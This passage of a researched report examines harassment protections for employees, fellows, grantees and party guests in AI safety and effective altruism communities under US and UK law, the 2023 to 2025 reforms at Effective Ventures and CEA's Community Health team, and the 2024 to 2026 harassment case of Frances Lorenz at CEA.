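| Housemate or party guest | Nobody, unless he is her landlord | The man, if he is her landlord or offers professional help | Nobody, unless he is her landlord |

### Employees and contractors

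Title VII applies only to an employer that has had at least 15 employees for 20 weeks of this year or last, according to the EEOC's *Coverage of Business/Private Employers*. Many AI safety nonprofits are smaller than that. The EEOC has no authority to extend the law to smaller employers, as it explained in *Title VII* (2012), a letter to someone who had described two years of sexual harassment by a former employer. However, if a small project is legally part of a larger charity, as CEA was part of Effective Ventures, all the charity's employees can count toward the 15.

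Title VII also leaves out independent contractors. Courts look at who controls the work, so an employer can't escape the law just by calling someone a contractor. But a woman who needs a court to decide whether she was an employee faces a long legal fight before the court considers the harassment.

California's workplace harassment law applies to employers with even one employee. It protects contractors, unpaid interns and volunteers as well as staff, according to a table from CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce. The harasser is also personally liable.

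Britain has no minimum employer size either. An employer is liable if one of its employees harasses another in the course of their work, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment. HCR Law's *In House Lawyers guide to the Duty to Prevent Sexual Harassment* (2025) explains that "employee" includes self-employed people whose contract requires them to do the work personally. A freelance researcher hired for her own expertise would probably qualify, but one who could send a substitute would not.

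Since October 26, 2024, British employers have also had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment. An employee cannot sue over a breach of this duty alone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the duty, and a tribunal that upholds her harassment claim can raise her compensation by up to 25 percent for the breach.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 changed several of these rules during 2026:

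- From April 6, workers who report sexual harassment gained stronger protection as whistleblowers.
- On October 1, the time limit for taking a harassment claim to a tribunal rose from three months to six.
- From October 30, employers must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment, and they can be liable when outsiders harass their staff.

An employer that must take "all reasonable steps" cannot choose a few and skip the rest. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, gives an invented example in its guidance *Sexual harassment*. A co-owner harasses a worker, and the organisation trains only the part of the business where she works and leaves an old policy unrevised. Acas thinks this is very unlikely to be enough. What is reasonable depends on an organisation's size, so a charity with four staff would have less to do than a university. The government can make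 regulations listing steps that count as reasonable, but it does not plan to do so until 2027.

Both countries also ban employers from retaliating, and an organisation breaks the law if it refuses to hire someone because she complained about another employer. That should help someone like Beth, who lost access to eight of ten employers in the earlier example. But she would have to prove why an employer never called her back, and the rule does not stop a funder from turning down her grant application because she complained.

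### Students and unpaid fellows

Title IX, a 1972 law, bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Universities now follow regulations from 2020, which came back into force after a federal court struck down their replacement in January 2025. A university must respond once it knows of sexual harassment in its programmes. The regulations cover assault, an employee making a benefit conditional on sex, and conduct that is severe, pervasive and objectively offensive. The man's two requests would probably not count by themselves, but they would if, as her professor, he had hinted that her funding depended on the answer.

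An AI safety course funded entirely by philanthropic grants has no Title IX duties, even if it closely resembles graduate school. In Britain, the Equality Act bars universities from harassing students and makes them liable for what their staff do, and England's regulator adds the conditions described earlier. But the new rule on harassment by outsiders protects only employees, so a student harassed by a visiting funder has less protection than a university employee would.

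American courts have often refused to treat unpaid interns as employees. A student on an unpaid placement at a psychiatric hospital alleged that a doctor there had sexually harassed her. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that she could not sue the hospital under Title VII, because it had not paid her, or under Title IX, because it was not running an education programme. An unpaid fellow at a small AI safety nonprofit outside California could be similarly unprotected, unless her state has its own rule.

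British law protects fellows better, though indirectly. The Equality Act bans harassment by organisations that provide vocational training or work experience, as many fellowships do. The duty to prevent harassment applies only if the fellow also counts as an employee. Volunteers who are not in training have less protection, since the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012, in a disability case, that a volunteer adviser fell outside the Act's employment rules. A stipend can help a fellow show that she is an employee, depending on what she has to do in return.

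### Grantees

California has the only rule here that was designed for people like the man at dinner. Section 51.9 of its Civil Code makes someone liable for sexual harassment outside employment, and a woman suing under it must prove three things, which FindLaw sets out in part:

1. She has a business, service or professional relationship with him, or he presents himself as able to help her establish one with himself or somebody else.
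2. He made sexual advances, or behaved in a sexual or hostile way because of her gender, and this was unwelcome and either severe or pervasive.
3. She has suffered or will suffer a financial loss, a disadvantage or a personal injury, which can include emotional distress.

In 2018 the legislature widened the rule by adding investors, elected officials, lobbyists, directors and producers to the examples of people who can be liable (LegiScan, *CA SB224*). The bill also removed a requirement that the relationship be hard for the person harassed to end. That requirement would have defeated many grantees' claims, because grantees can hand the money back. Grantmakers are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and a grantmaker's position closely resembles an investor's.

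The second element, that the conduct be severe or pervasive, is the hard one to prove. In a 2009 California Supreme Court case, a woman whose son was the beneficiary of a trust said that one of the trustees had hinted he would vote for a payment she wanted if she slept with him, and had made a crude sexual threat later that day. The court held that this was neither severe nor pervasive. A grantee whom a funder harassed once, over dinner, would therefore struggle to win, although she would have a stronger case if he then blocked her grant.

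No federal law fills the gap in other states. In Britain, a funder that invites applications from the public may count as providing a service, and the Equality Act bars service providers from harassing people who use or seek their services. The Act would be harder to apply to a funder that finds grantees through its own contacts, which is how much of AI safety's money is given out.

Many people who depend on a funder work for an organisation it supports, and in Britain their legal protection improved on October 30. Burrows's *New third-party harassment rules* includes donors and funders among the people charity staff deal with in their work. If a funder's representative harasses a charity's employee, the charity can now be liable unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. (Britain had a weaker version of this rule until 2013.) The employee's claim is against the charity, not the funder,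 so a small charity may have to confront the person it relies on for its budget. Some of the steps are simple, though. The charity could avoid sending junior staff to dinner alone with the representative, and ask the funder to send somebody else.

### Housemates and party guests

Once the two have no professional connection, she mostly has the same rights as anyone else. Police can investigate an assault. Courts in both countries can order someone to stop a campaign of harassment, but two requests in one evening would hardly count as a campaign.

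In both countries, landlords have a duty not to harass their tenants. This could matter in a group house if one person holds the lease and decides who gets a room, as the leaders of the San Francisco house in TIME's report did. An ordinary housemate has no such duty, even if he is friends with another housemate's funder.

An employer can be responsible for harassment outside the office. McDonald (2026) notes in *Christmas parties and third-party harassment* that third-party harassment can happen outside the workplace, such as at a party that an organisation hosts for its staff. But Crossland Solicitors' *Preventing sexual harassment in the workplace* suggests that tribunals would probably consider a visit to someone's home too remote from work. If a dozen researchers from different organisations go to a friend's house, none of their employers is likely to be liable for what happens there.

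In California, a guest can sue if the man presented himself as able to get her a job or a grant and she can prove the other elements of her claim, though people rarely make such offers explicitly at a party.

### What charity trustees must do

British charity law covers more people than employment law. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, expects trustees to take reasonable steps to safeguard beneficiaries, volunteers and people at their events. A charity that runs a conference therefore has responsibilities even to attendees who have no contract with anybody. Trustees should have a safeguarding policy that staff follow, deal with allegations properly, and report serious incidents, including alleged ones, to the Commission. They remain responsible even if they delegate the work.

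The woman gets no compensation through this system. The Commission examines how the trustees responded but does not decide whether the man harassed her. It can issue a warning, disqualify a trustee or open an inquiry, and it opened one into Effective Ventures over other matters. Trustees also can't act on complaints that never reach them, as in the Cotton-Barratt case.

American charities have no general equivalent. State attorneys general supervise them, but mainly to protect their money.

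### Confidentiality agreements

Employers and individuals sometimes use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to stop people from talking about harassment. Since December 2022, the federal Speak Out Act has prevented courts from enforcing NDAs in disputes over sexual harassment or assault if the person signed before the dispute arose. The Act covers a clause in a contract signed on the first day of a job, but not a settlement signed after a complaint.

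Since 2019, California has barred settlements that hide the facts of a sexual harassment claim, including a claim under Section 51.9, once the claimant has filed it with a court or state agency. The parties can still keep the settlement amount secret, and the claimant can ask to keep her identity private. A grantee who settles before filing does not get this protection.

Britain's rules are changing quickly:

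| Who can speak despite an NDA | From when | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, students, members and visiting speakers at English universities | August 1, 2025 | Complaints of harassment, bullying and sexual misconduct |
| Victims and direct witnesses of crime | October 1, 2025 | Only to certain people, such as police, lawyers and close family |
| The same victims and witnesses | January 2027 | To anyone |
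| Workers who experience or witness harassment | January 2027 | New agreements with their employer only |
| Freelancers and members of the public | No date | Government will announce next steps in 2027 |

The January dates come from the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), published on November 24. The rule for workers will still allow some NDAs, because some people who report harassment want privacy. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on the details, suggested allowing an NDA only if the worker has asked for it in writing after getting independent advice, perhaps with 14 days to change their mind.

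The same consultation acknowledges that the rule will not cover self-employed people, or anyone on a work placement who does not legally count as a worker. Nor will it cover people on secondment in their dealings with the host organisation. So a seconded AI safety fellow could be free to talk about the organisation that pays her but not about her host.

NDAs can silence people even when no court would enforce them. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, the British MP Layla Moran (2026) describes women who reported sexual assaults at an Oxford college, which then presented them with gagging orders. The orders were not legally binding, but the women believed they could not talk even to their doctors. Moran wants to ban lawyers from drafting such clauses in any civil case, which would protect freelancers and grantees without the law having to define either group.

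### The weakest cover

Housemates and party guests have the least protection, but the gap in protection for independent researchers who live on grants is a more serious problem for these communities. These researchers do much the same work as employees and may depend even more on one person's opinion. In most American states, no harassment statute clearly covers their relationship with a funder. In Britain, the duty to prevent harassment and the new rules on harassment by outsiders and on NDAs don't protect them, because all of these require an employer. The next most serious gap affects unpaid fellows and contractors at small American nonprofits outside California.

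California comes closest to covering them, because its rule depends on what the harasser can do for the victim's career, not on who employs the victim. But the conduct must still be severe or pervasive, and few junior researchers could afford to sue. Without new legislation, funders could write into their grant agreements a right for grantees to complain about the funder's own staff.

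## Reforms in effective altruism, 2023 to 2025

CEA's Community Health team takes complaints from people regardless of who employs them, including grantees and party guests who have no legal claim against anybody. Two scandals changed the team and the charities around it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures (EV) three months later. Over the next three years, EV replaced its trustees and began to break itself up, CEA put its rules in writing, and a few insiders drew up a long list of other reforms. They published many policies but very little evidence about whether the policies worked.

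### What happens to a report

Three community liaisons take most reports. In *Contact people for the EA community*, Wise, Low and Darnell invite people to get in touch about anything in the community that made them uncomfortable, or for advice on a difficult situation. People can also use an anonymous form.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets the person reporting choose how the team may use her information. She can limit it to one caseworker, let the accused hear a summary, or ask the team to do nothing unless other people complain. The last option resembles Callisto's sealed reports, except that a caseworker does the matching instead of software.

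If the complainant agrees, the caseworker shares her account with the accused and asks for his. Wise wrote in a 2022 description of the work that the two usually agree on the basic facts but disagree about what they meant. Like CFAR's panel, the team can't make anyone cooperate, and Wise sometimes remains unsure what happened.

If the person reporting doesn't want the accused to know, the team hears only one side. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. An ex-partner said he had intimidated her during an argument, and people in a place where he used to live called him pushy. One of them said he had pressed to stay in their house when they wanted him to leave. Wise turned him away from CEA's conferences but could not tell him why, because none of his accusers would let her identify them. He therefore had no chance to tell her if, for example, two of them were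 close friends. Wise concedes that a court would never proceed this way, and that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view a lot.

Unlike universities with compulsory reporting rules, Wise generally won't break confidentiality to protect other people, because she thinks they would stop confiding in her.

The team can ask conference admissions staff to refuse someone, but it does not run admissions itself. It can also warn a local group's organiser about a person, or recommend against them for roles such as community organising, though it usually doesn't make such recommendations for research or writing jobs. It very rarely warns the public.

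Grantmakers also sometimes ask the team for advice. One had heard vague reports of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the source, found that the incident was more minor than rumoured, and told the grantmaker so with the source's permission, which helped the accused. But a commenter under Wise's post quoted a 2021 email in which Wise had written that it was hard to keep complaints made to CEA separate from what funders hear. Wise replied that she should develop a clearer policy.

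Her post also summarises a year of cases, from roughly 2021. She gives the total as 19, though the list has 20 entries. Grouped by the main response, they are:

| Main response | Entries |
|---|---|
| Barred someone from conferences, or removed them from an online group | 3 |
| Spoke to the person who had caused harm or discomfort | 3 |
| Advised or informed a funder | 3 |
| Advised organisers, event hosts or the people affected | 7 |
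| Took no action, or declined to help | 4 |

Only two people on the list lost access to a conference. In another case, someone reported a sexual assault from years earlier but did not want the attacker excluded, because the two were already in a restorative justice programme. Wise met the attacker and said she would warn others after any further violation. The list doesn't record whether anyone on it caused trouble again. A similar list for each later year would help show whether the reforms changed how the team works.

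There is no separate appeal stage. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone with a complaint about the team can write to Wise, who now manages it, then to her manager, and then to Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA. All three work for CEA. Steve would also struggle to appeal without knowing what people have said about him.

Some people have found the team very helpful. *My experience with the Community Health team* describes its support during a difficult situation in 2021 and argues that a central team is crucial for spotting patterns of behaviour, since separate local organisers might each see only one minor incident. This is a good reason to have one team, but the advantage is lost if one caseworker holds all the reports and nobody checks her interpretation of them, as in the Cotton-Barratt case.

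Employers, landlords, funders and local organisers don't have to follow the team's advice. The team is also not CEA's HR department, and that distinction mattered in a harassment case among CEA's staff that began in late 2024.

### New rules for the team

The Community Health team reviewed its own work after Cotton-Barratt resigned. According to *Community Health & Special Projects*, an update from May 2023, one member consulted HR professionals, ombudspeople and an employment lawyer, while another reread the reports about Cotton-Barratt. The team also wrote up anonymised past cases and asked outsiders how they would have handled them. In early 2024 the EV boards ordered written policies, which the charities' lawyers had to approve.

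| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| A rule for cases involving a caseworker's friends | CEA published one, which also covers housemates, past and present partners, and people who have funded the caseworker personally |
| A rule on when others must know | The confidentiality policy, in force from August 2024, sets out when EV's managers, lawyers or regulators may learn of a report |
| Less reliance on one person's judgement | Wise described a recent difficult case in which two caseworkers wrote separate proposals before agreeing on one |
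| Independent opinions on complaints about leaders | CEA offers to discuss "the possibility of hiring an outside second opinion" |
| Better checks on new trustees | The boards said they had begun to consult the team and to check backgrounds and references independently |

In early 2024 Wise also said that caseworkers met each month to check whether they were following the agreed practices. According to CEA's policies, between 2015 and August 2024 the team once acted against a reporter's wishes because someone was in serious danger, and EV once shared the team's information for legal reasons, with everyone's consent. These figures suggest that breaches of confidentiality are rare, but they do not show whether a caseworker has ever passed on a friend's case or how often a second opinion has changed a decision.

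The conflict-of-interest rule would have kept Wise from handling complaints about Cotton-Barratt, who was her friend. The rule is weaker now that she runs the team, because a colleague who takes over one of her cases may be someone she manages.

The confidentiality policy makes a bigger difference, because EV may take disciplinary action over serious misconduct by its staff or volunteers even if the person who reported it doesn't want that. EV may also have to tell the Charity Commission about a serious concern involving a trustee. A complaint like the one Wise received in 2021 would therefore be much more likely to reach people who could remove the person accused.

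The reporter loses some control in exchange. CEA tries to make up for this by letting her find out in advance whether someone works for EV. She can email a list of names from a throwaway address to an assistant, who does not pass them to the caseworkers. If the answer is yes, she may decide to say nothing more. This is fair to her, but if all of a trustee's victims made the same choice, nobody with authority would learn about him.

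### The regulator's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened its inquiry into EV's British charity in December 2022 because of FTX. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. After Cotton-Barratt resigned, the trustees reported a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, and the Commission added it to the inquiry.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published in May 2024, concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly after FTX failed. It also found weak governance before then:

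- Trustees and staff had no formal training or guidance on conflicts of interest.
- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed.
- The charity had financial policies but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew.

The Commission's inquiry found no evidence that anyone had mishandled a conflict of interest over FTX money. The Commission said that the trustees had investigated safeguarding concerns on their own initiative and updated their policies. It thought the new policies still needed strengthening and gave formal advice in January 2024, but it imposed no penalty.

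Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use that phrase, and it listed failings, though it said the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity. It also described the safeguarding matter as an "isolated serious incident", which is hard to reconcile with the boards' own findings of repeated conduct a few months earlier. The inquiry is better evidence of how the trustees responded than of how much misconduct occurred.

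Effective Ventures' *EV updates* post of December 2023 reported that its two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Mintz, a law firm hired by EV, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV did not publish Mintz's report. EV said it had also tightened its checks on donors, rewritten key policies and hired more lawyers, and the Commission confirmed that its legal and finance teams were stronger.

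The boards changed almost completely. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* lists only three trustees for the British charity, all appointed between May 2023 and March 2024, after both scandals. But the Commission warned in its inquiry report that conflicts of interest are more likely on a small board.

Nicole Ross, who led the Community Health team, had also been a trustee of Effective Ventures' American charity since 2022, and so helped to govern her own employer. Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* announced in early 2024 that she was leaving the board but keeping her job. One new trustee had run human resources at a clothing retailer, which was useful experience given EV's recent history, but she was also a senior employee of Open Philanthropy, the funder that the Community Health team was least able to judge independently.

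### Splitting up Effective Ventures

In December 2023, Effective Ventures (EV) said it would turn its projects into independent organisations within one to two years. It argued that recent events had made the downsides of centralisation clearer. Commenters on the announcement thought shared legal liability was a major reason for the split, and one named the Community Health team as a source of legal risk for the other projects. An EV representative said the Charity Commission had not encouraged the split.

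80,000 Hours (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had left Effective Ventures (EV) and set up two British entities, each with its own board. CEA took longer to leave. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) set a target of July 1, 2025, for CEA to leave together with EA Funds, a group of four grantmaking funds. EV's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) still described CEA as an EV project and referred to new legal entities that "may eventually" take over some projects' plans.

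After the split, a board that oversees one organisation can give it more attention than part-time trustees could give to a dozen, and an employee of 80,000 Hours can complain to directors who do not govern CEA. But no board can now ban someone from all these projects at once, as EV's boards did with Cotton-Barratt.

The merger puts the Community Health team in the same organisation as EA Funds, whose Long-Term Future Fund supports AI safety work. calebp and colleagues acknowledge that grantmakers inside CEA could be biased towards CEA's interests. A caseworker could face a similar bias if an applicant accused a fund manager of harassment, because the caseworker would be judging a colleague. When EA Funds announced the merger, it had two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. Many of them presumably have other jobs in the same community.

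Nobody appears to have compared complaints, or staff's willingness to make them, before and after the split.

### The reform project

In spring 2023 Wise started an "EA reform taskforce", a name she soon dropped because it made the work sound more official than it was. *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023) lists the three main participants as Wise, who worked for CEA; Sam Donald, a strategy fellow at Open Philanthropy; and Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research institute. About a dozen others contributed. Any serious reform would have had to constrain CEA and Open Philanthropy, where two of the three main participants worked.

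Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, put the total effort at about two person-months, most of it Wise's. She interviewed around 20 people in six countries and read almost every forum post and comment on reform from the previous year. The group produced:

- private advice to two large organisations about their boards, which both were already reviewing;
- conflict-of-interest advice for grantmakers;
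- a guide to whistleblowing;
- advice from people who had worked at organisations with bad leaders.

They left the larger projects to others, including an investigation team, better HR support for small organisations and a full inquiry into EA's ties to FTX. They found few "clear wins", because thoughtful people often thought a proposal others liked would do harm. The published results don't show how many organisations followed the advice.

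The most relevant idea that was dropped was a code of conduct for leaders, board members and grantmakers. *Further possible projects on EA reform* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) suggested that the code could rule out sexual or romantic relationships with people a leader manages or mentors, and ask leaders to take extra care over consent and avoid situations where somebody feels they owe a favour. Wise and Gooen reasoned that one employer's HR rules don't cover every setting where a powerful person can do harm.

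They listed several obstacles: nobody could enforce the code, staff might feel over-policed, and employers, at least in California, probably could not legally punish staff for breaking it outside work. These are real problems, but a code can have some effect without punishment. A junior person could point to it when she says no, and a leader who had signed it publicly could not claim he didn't know the rules. A rule against relationships with one's own mentees would also be easy to state, which answers the worry that nobody could agree on the specifics.

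### Grantmakers, partners and housemates

Most conflict-of-interest policies deal with problems like giving a contract to a relative. *COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) deals with a grantmaker whose whole social circle knows he can hand out money. Wise recommended that rules also cover volunteers, and perhaps people whom grantmakers regularly ask for opinions about applicants. That would include many gatekeepers with no formal role.

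Wise advised grantmakers not to ask out or date anyone they have funded, except perhaps after time has passed and one of them has changed roles. If a relationship already exists, the applicant should be told that someone else will decide on any future grants. Otherwise a grantee might start a relationship, or stay in one, because she fears losing her funding. Wise also wanted the rules to be public so that grantees could tell when a grantmaker was breaking them.

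Policies differ on how to treat partners and housemates:

| Policy | Romantic partner | Housemate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 draft | Grantmaker steps back, including for recent partners | Grantmaker may take part, but the fund discloses the tie publicly |
| Wise's 2023 advice | A high-level conflict | Grantmaker discloses the tie but need not step back |
| Coefficient Giving's current summary | Grantmaker discloses it; lawyers recommend what to do | Not named in the list of ties to disclose |

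Habryka (2020) published the first of these rules in *Request for Feedback*, before either scandal, so not all of the rules were a response to the scandals. EA Funds' general policy is stricter. By default, grantmakers don't discuss or vote on applications from partners, close friends or people they live with.

The stricter rule should apply to housemates. A grantmaker who turns down a housemate's application still has to live with him, and may lose the room if the housemate holds the lease. Wise acknowledges the counterargument that people often know most about the projects closest to them, but a grantmaker can pass on what he knows without taking part in the decision.

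Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* matters most because of the amount of money involved. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, mentees and other possible conflicts, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the grant's other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. Failing to disclose a conflict can count against staff at work, but disclosing too much never does.

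An earlier summary, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had much the same rules. The current version leaves out the earlier one's example of an employee investigating a grant to a friend or romantic partner, and adds a section that discourages staff from joining nonprofits' boards, especially those of grantees. That section would cover a seat like the one Holden Karnofsky took at OpenAI.

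The foundation publicly disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI, but Coefficient's current summary describes only internal disclosure. Private disclosure may encourage staff to be more open about their relationships, but outsiders can't check whether the rules work. The summary also gives no figures on how often staff recuse themselves from grants.

Conflict-of-interest rules also do little about harassment. If a grantmaker propositions an applicant at a party and she refuses, he has no relationship to disclose. Wise's advice does cover asking people out, but only people the grantmaker has already funded. A better rule would also cover current applicants and anyone who has recently asked the grantmaker about funding.

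### The case for an independent complaints body

Wise, a member of the Community Health team, and Gooen proposed an alternative to the team for complaints about the leaders of EV or Open Philanthropy, or about the team itself. They wrote that people shouldn't expect a team to police its own bosses and main funders correctly. The alternative could be one contractor, a network of HR professionals and investigators, or people who do similar work in religious or housing communities. The Community Health team could also leave CEA and raise its own money.

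Cost is a weak objection to funding investigations. Ben Pace's price for continuing to do investigations like his one into Nonlinear was about $800,000 a year, less than 0.25% of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. A professional investigator paid by the case would probably cost much less. Wise and Gooen did not know how many cases there would be, which is another reason to pay by the case.

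Legal risk is more serious. An investigator can face a libel suit for publishing a finding, as Pace nearly did, and may face one for warning funders privately. One commenter on EV's plans argued that when organisations with different levels of legal risk share an entity, some become too cautious or others carry too much risk. A separate body would protect CEA's conferences and funds from lawsuits over complaints, but it would need insurance and money for lawyers. A small body that couldn't afford them might drop its most important cases.

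The body would also need a way to make people cooperate. Wise and Gooen suggested that other organisations could refuse to work with anyone who rejected an investigation. With Coefficient's backing, this threat would be very effective, and it would give the investigators power over people's livelihoods. They warned that a chief operating officer for all of EA, another idea on their list, could easily be "either powerless, or tyrannical". A complaints body runs the same risk, so it would need to give reasons for its decisions, hear the accused and allow appeals to somebody else.

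The hardest problem may be finding people whom both sides trust. The Community Health team looked for people who had shown good judgement about the community and did not depend on EV or Open Philanthropy, but found very few. Several earlier projects had failed because their staff burned out or made decisions that others thought were bad. After Cotton-Barratt resigned, three community members volunteered as alternative contacts, which gave people somewhere else to turn but did not add any power to investigate. An experienced outsider is probably a better choice than an insider, who can't set aside existing friendships. The outsider can learn how the community works by interviewing people.

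With more places to complain, reports about the same man could be split between them, and nobody would see the pattern. The body and the Community Health team could compare the names of the people accused, with the reporters' consent, but this would make the body somewhat less independent.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has tried to write an independent complaints route into its rules. Its *Sexual Harassment Policy* requires a safeguarding contact to acknowledge a report within three working days and to give the accused a summary of the allegations before any formal action. The contact can separate the people involved without deciding who is at fault and, unlike CEA's team, may continue with a case after the complainant withdraws if other members might be at risk. Complaints about the contact or senior leaders go to an outside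 adviser, whose name is still "to be confirmed".

A body that heard only complaints about leaders, major funders and the Community Health team would avoid many of these problems. It would have few cases, could hire investigators as needed, and would leave ordinary disputes to the existing team. Under CEA's current rules, caseworkers take such a complaint to CEA's leadership or lawyers to discuss alternatives, even though the complaint may be about one of those leaders.

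## The harassment case at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024 to 2026

A case among CEA's own staff tested its new rules. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Frances Lorenz (2026) writes that a colleague sent senior managers a document that included an account of her rape, and that they did almost nothing about it for nine months. Lorenz had spent three years helping to run EA Global, CEA's main conference series. She published her account on the EA Forum on February 27, 2026, and Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, replied there on March 3.

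Two investigations upheld Lorenz's complaint, and Robinson has admitted serious mistakes. Nobody has published the investigators' reports, so outsiders know the findings only from Lorenz's quotations and summaries. CEA could correct any misquotation, and Robinson's reply disputes none of the quotations. Only Lorenz's account supports other details, such as what people told her in meetings.

### What the colleague wrote

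In the summer of 2024, someone raped Lorenz. The attack had nothing to do with CEA or EA. She reported it to the police and took three weeks of medical leave.

That November a colleague, whom she calls Riley, sent a long document to HR, Robinson, his own manager and two other colleagues. Robinson says Riley was complaining to HR about a colleague's behaviour. He does not say which colleague, and Lorenz understands that the document discussed several employees and community members.

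The part about Lorenz described the rape, which Riley called "sex". It also speculated about her mental health and commented on her partner and friends. Riley recounted asking her out twice, once by text and once at a CEA retreat, and wrote that he was now glad she had refused. CEA's later summary of the passages about her left out his personal feelings and was still several pages long.

Lorenz gives Riley's side only as CEA's lawyers relayed it to her. They told her he had been trying to decide whether to stay at CEA, and that the document was about more than her. According to Lorenz's partner, who answered questions under the post, Riley and Lorenz were on different teams and shared no projects.

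### Nine months

Lorenz found out from one of the recipients, a few months after that colleague received the document. The colleague read parts of it aloud to her, would not give her a copy, and kept asking her not to tell HR.

Lorenz went to the Community Health team. Her team and Riley's were sharing a room at the time, and her partner says Community Health got the teams separated. CEA then asked Community Health not to get involved any further, because this was a matter for HR. The room change is the only protective step anyone describes from those nine months. No manager spoke to Lorenz about the document, and Robinson, who had read it, went on dealing with her as if nothing had happened.

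She writes that she froze when she ran into Riley at the office, and that she avoided the cafeteria and sometimes skipped lunch. Her therapist noted that her symptoms of post-traumatic stress were getting worse.

She didn't file a formal complaint until August 2025. In a later essay, *After reflections*, she explains that she had not thought of what happened as workplace harassment with a legal remedy. "Real experiences are not cases," she writes. She had felt ashamed, was dealing with the police investigation, no longer trusted HR, and shared a house with two people who worked from the same office. Waiting for a formal complaint in these circumstances may delay an employer's response for a long time, and CEA already had the evidence in writing.

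### The first investigation

Lorenz took her complaint to CEA's legal team. Her team's director pressed for an outside review, and CEA hired external counsel to decide whether Riley had harassed her. But CEA's legal team did the interviews itself, which gave it a lot of influence over what the outside lawyer saw. Lorenz asked to read the document before the decision. The legal team said it would look into this, but she did not get to see it.

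In October 2025 the legal team told her that external counsel had concluded it was harassment. The team had asked counsel to apply the general test for harassment, not the one for sexual harassment. It later explained that she had never specifically asked for the sexual harassment test.

Lorenz wanted CEA to keep Riley away temporarily from staff retreats and from EA Global, which it was her job to organise and which he did not have to attend. CEA refused. It offered:

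- a no-contact order, with both of them still working from the same Oxford office and invited to the same events;
- a doctor's appointment and an occupational health assessment for her;
- training for all managers;
- updated policies;
- other actions that it said it could not disclose.

CEA's undisclosed actions may have included disciplining Riley. But a no-contact order is hard to follow in an organisation of about 50 people, and staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times" to make it work. Under these arrangements, the person he had harassed would have had to plan her movements around him. CEA could have asked Riley to stay away from the conferences, which would have been a small burden on him.

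Lorenz thought the conditions intolerable and resigned.

### The appeal

Lorenz was leaving, but she appealed to the board because she wanted written findings directly from somebody outside CEA. The board appointed a second investigator, who interviewed the people involved.

The investigator concluded that the conduct was sexual harassment under the Equality Act. He also wrote that "reasonable steps were not taken" to prevent sexual harassment when Riley wrote and circulated the document. Britain's legal duty to take such steps had come into force only weeks earlier. Lorenz calls the failure to take them a breach of that duty, and the investigator's wording supports her, though no tribunal or regulator has ruled on it.

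CEA had told him that its employees can be unusually open with their managers and value candid conversation, but he did not accept this as mitigation. He found it hard to understand why none of the managers had seen that the material was too personal to share, even if they did not recognise it as sexual harassment. He also criticised CEA for not showing Lorenz the document before the first decision.

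By Lorenz's account, he saw no evidence that managers had believed sexual harassment was happening and ignored it. She also does not believe that the leadership knowingly enabled harassment, and instead blames negligence and ignorance.

The two investigations examined the same document but differed in several ways:

| | First investigation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired the investigator | CEA | The board |
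| Who did the interviews | CEA's legal team | The investigator |
| Legal test | Harassment | Sexual harassment |
| Managers who had received the document | Not investigated | The investigator considered their failure to act |
| Riley afterwards | Stayed, under a no-contact order | Resigned after CEA "initiated a process" |

### Settlement and apology

Robinson contacted Lorenz on the day the investigator shared his report. He sent her a written apology that used the words "sexual harassment". She found it genuine. Until then, she says, CEA had in effect apologised only for how it handled the sharing of her personal data. By this time, CEA had hired an experienced HR manager and announced a new policy on professional and personal interactions.

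Lorenz agreed not to bring legal claims, in return for compensation. CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her on the agreement. The lawyer was surprised that CEA had left out a confidentiality clause. Lorenz had already told a board member that she would sign nothing that stopped her from writing about the case.

She credits CEA for never trying to discourage her from publishing, but points out that settling suited CEA, since without an agreement she could have both published and sued. The strength of her legal position is uncertain. The usual time limit for a harassment claim was then three months, and Riley had sent the document nine months before she complained. A tribunal can extend the limit, or count later events as part of the same conduct, but she could not have relied on either. For the first few months she could not have brought a claim, because she did not know the document existed.

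### Why the outcome changed

In October 2025 CEA was willing to keep Riley in the same office as Lorenz. Some months later it started the process that led to Riley's resignation, although the document had not changed. Lorenz asked Robinson why, and listed the two new developments she knew of: she had told the board that she would write publicly, and a senior, respected man in the community had contacted Robinson to express deep concern. Robinson did not answer her question in his public reply, and said there were legal limits on what he could share.

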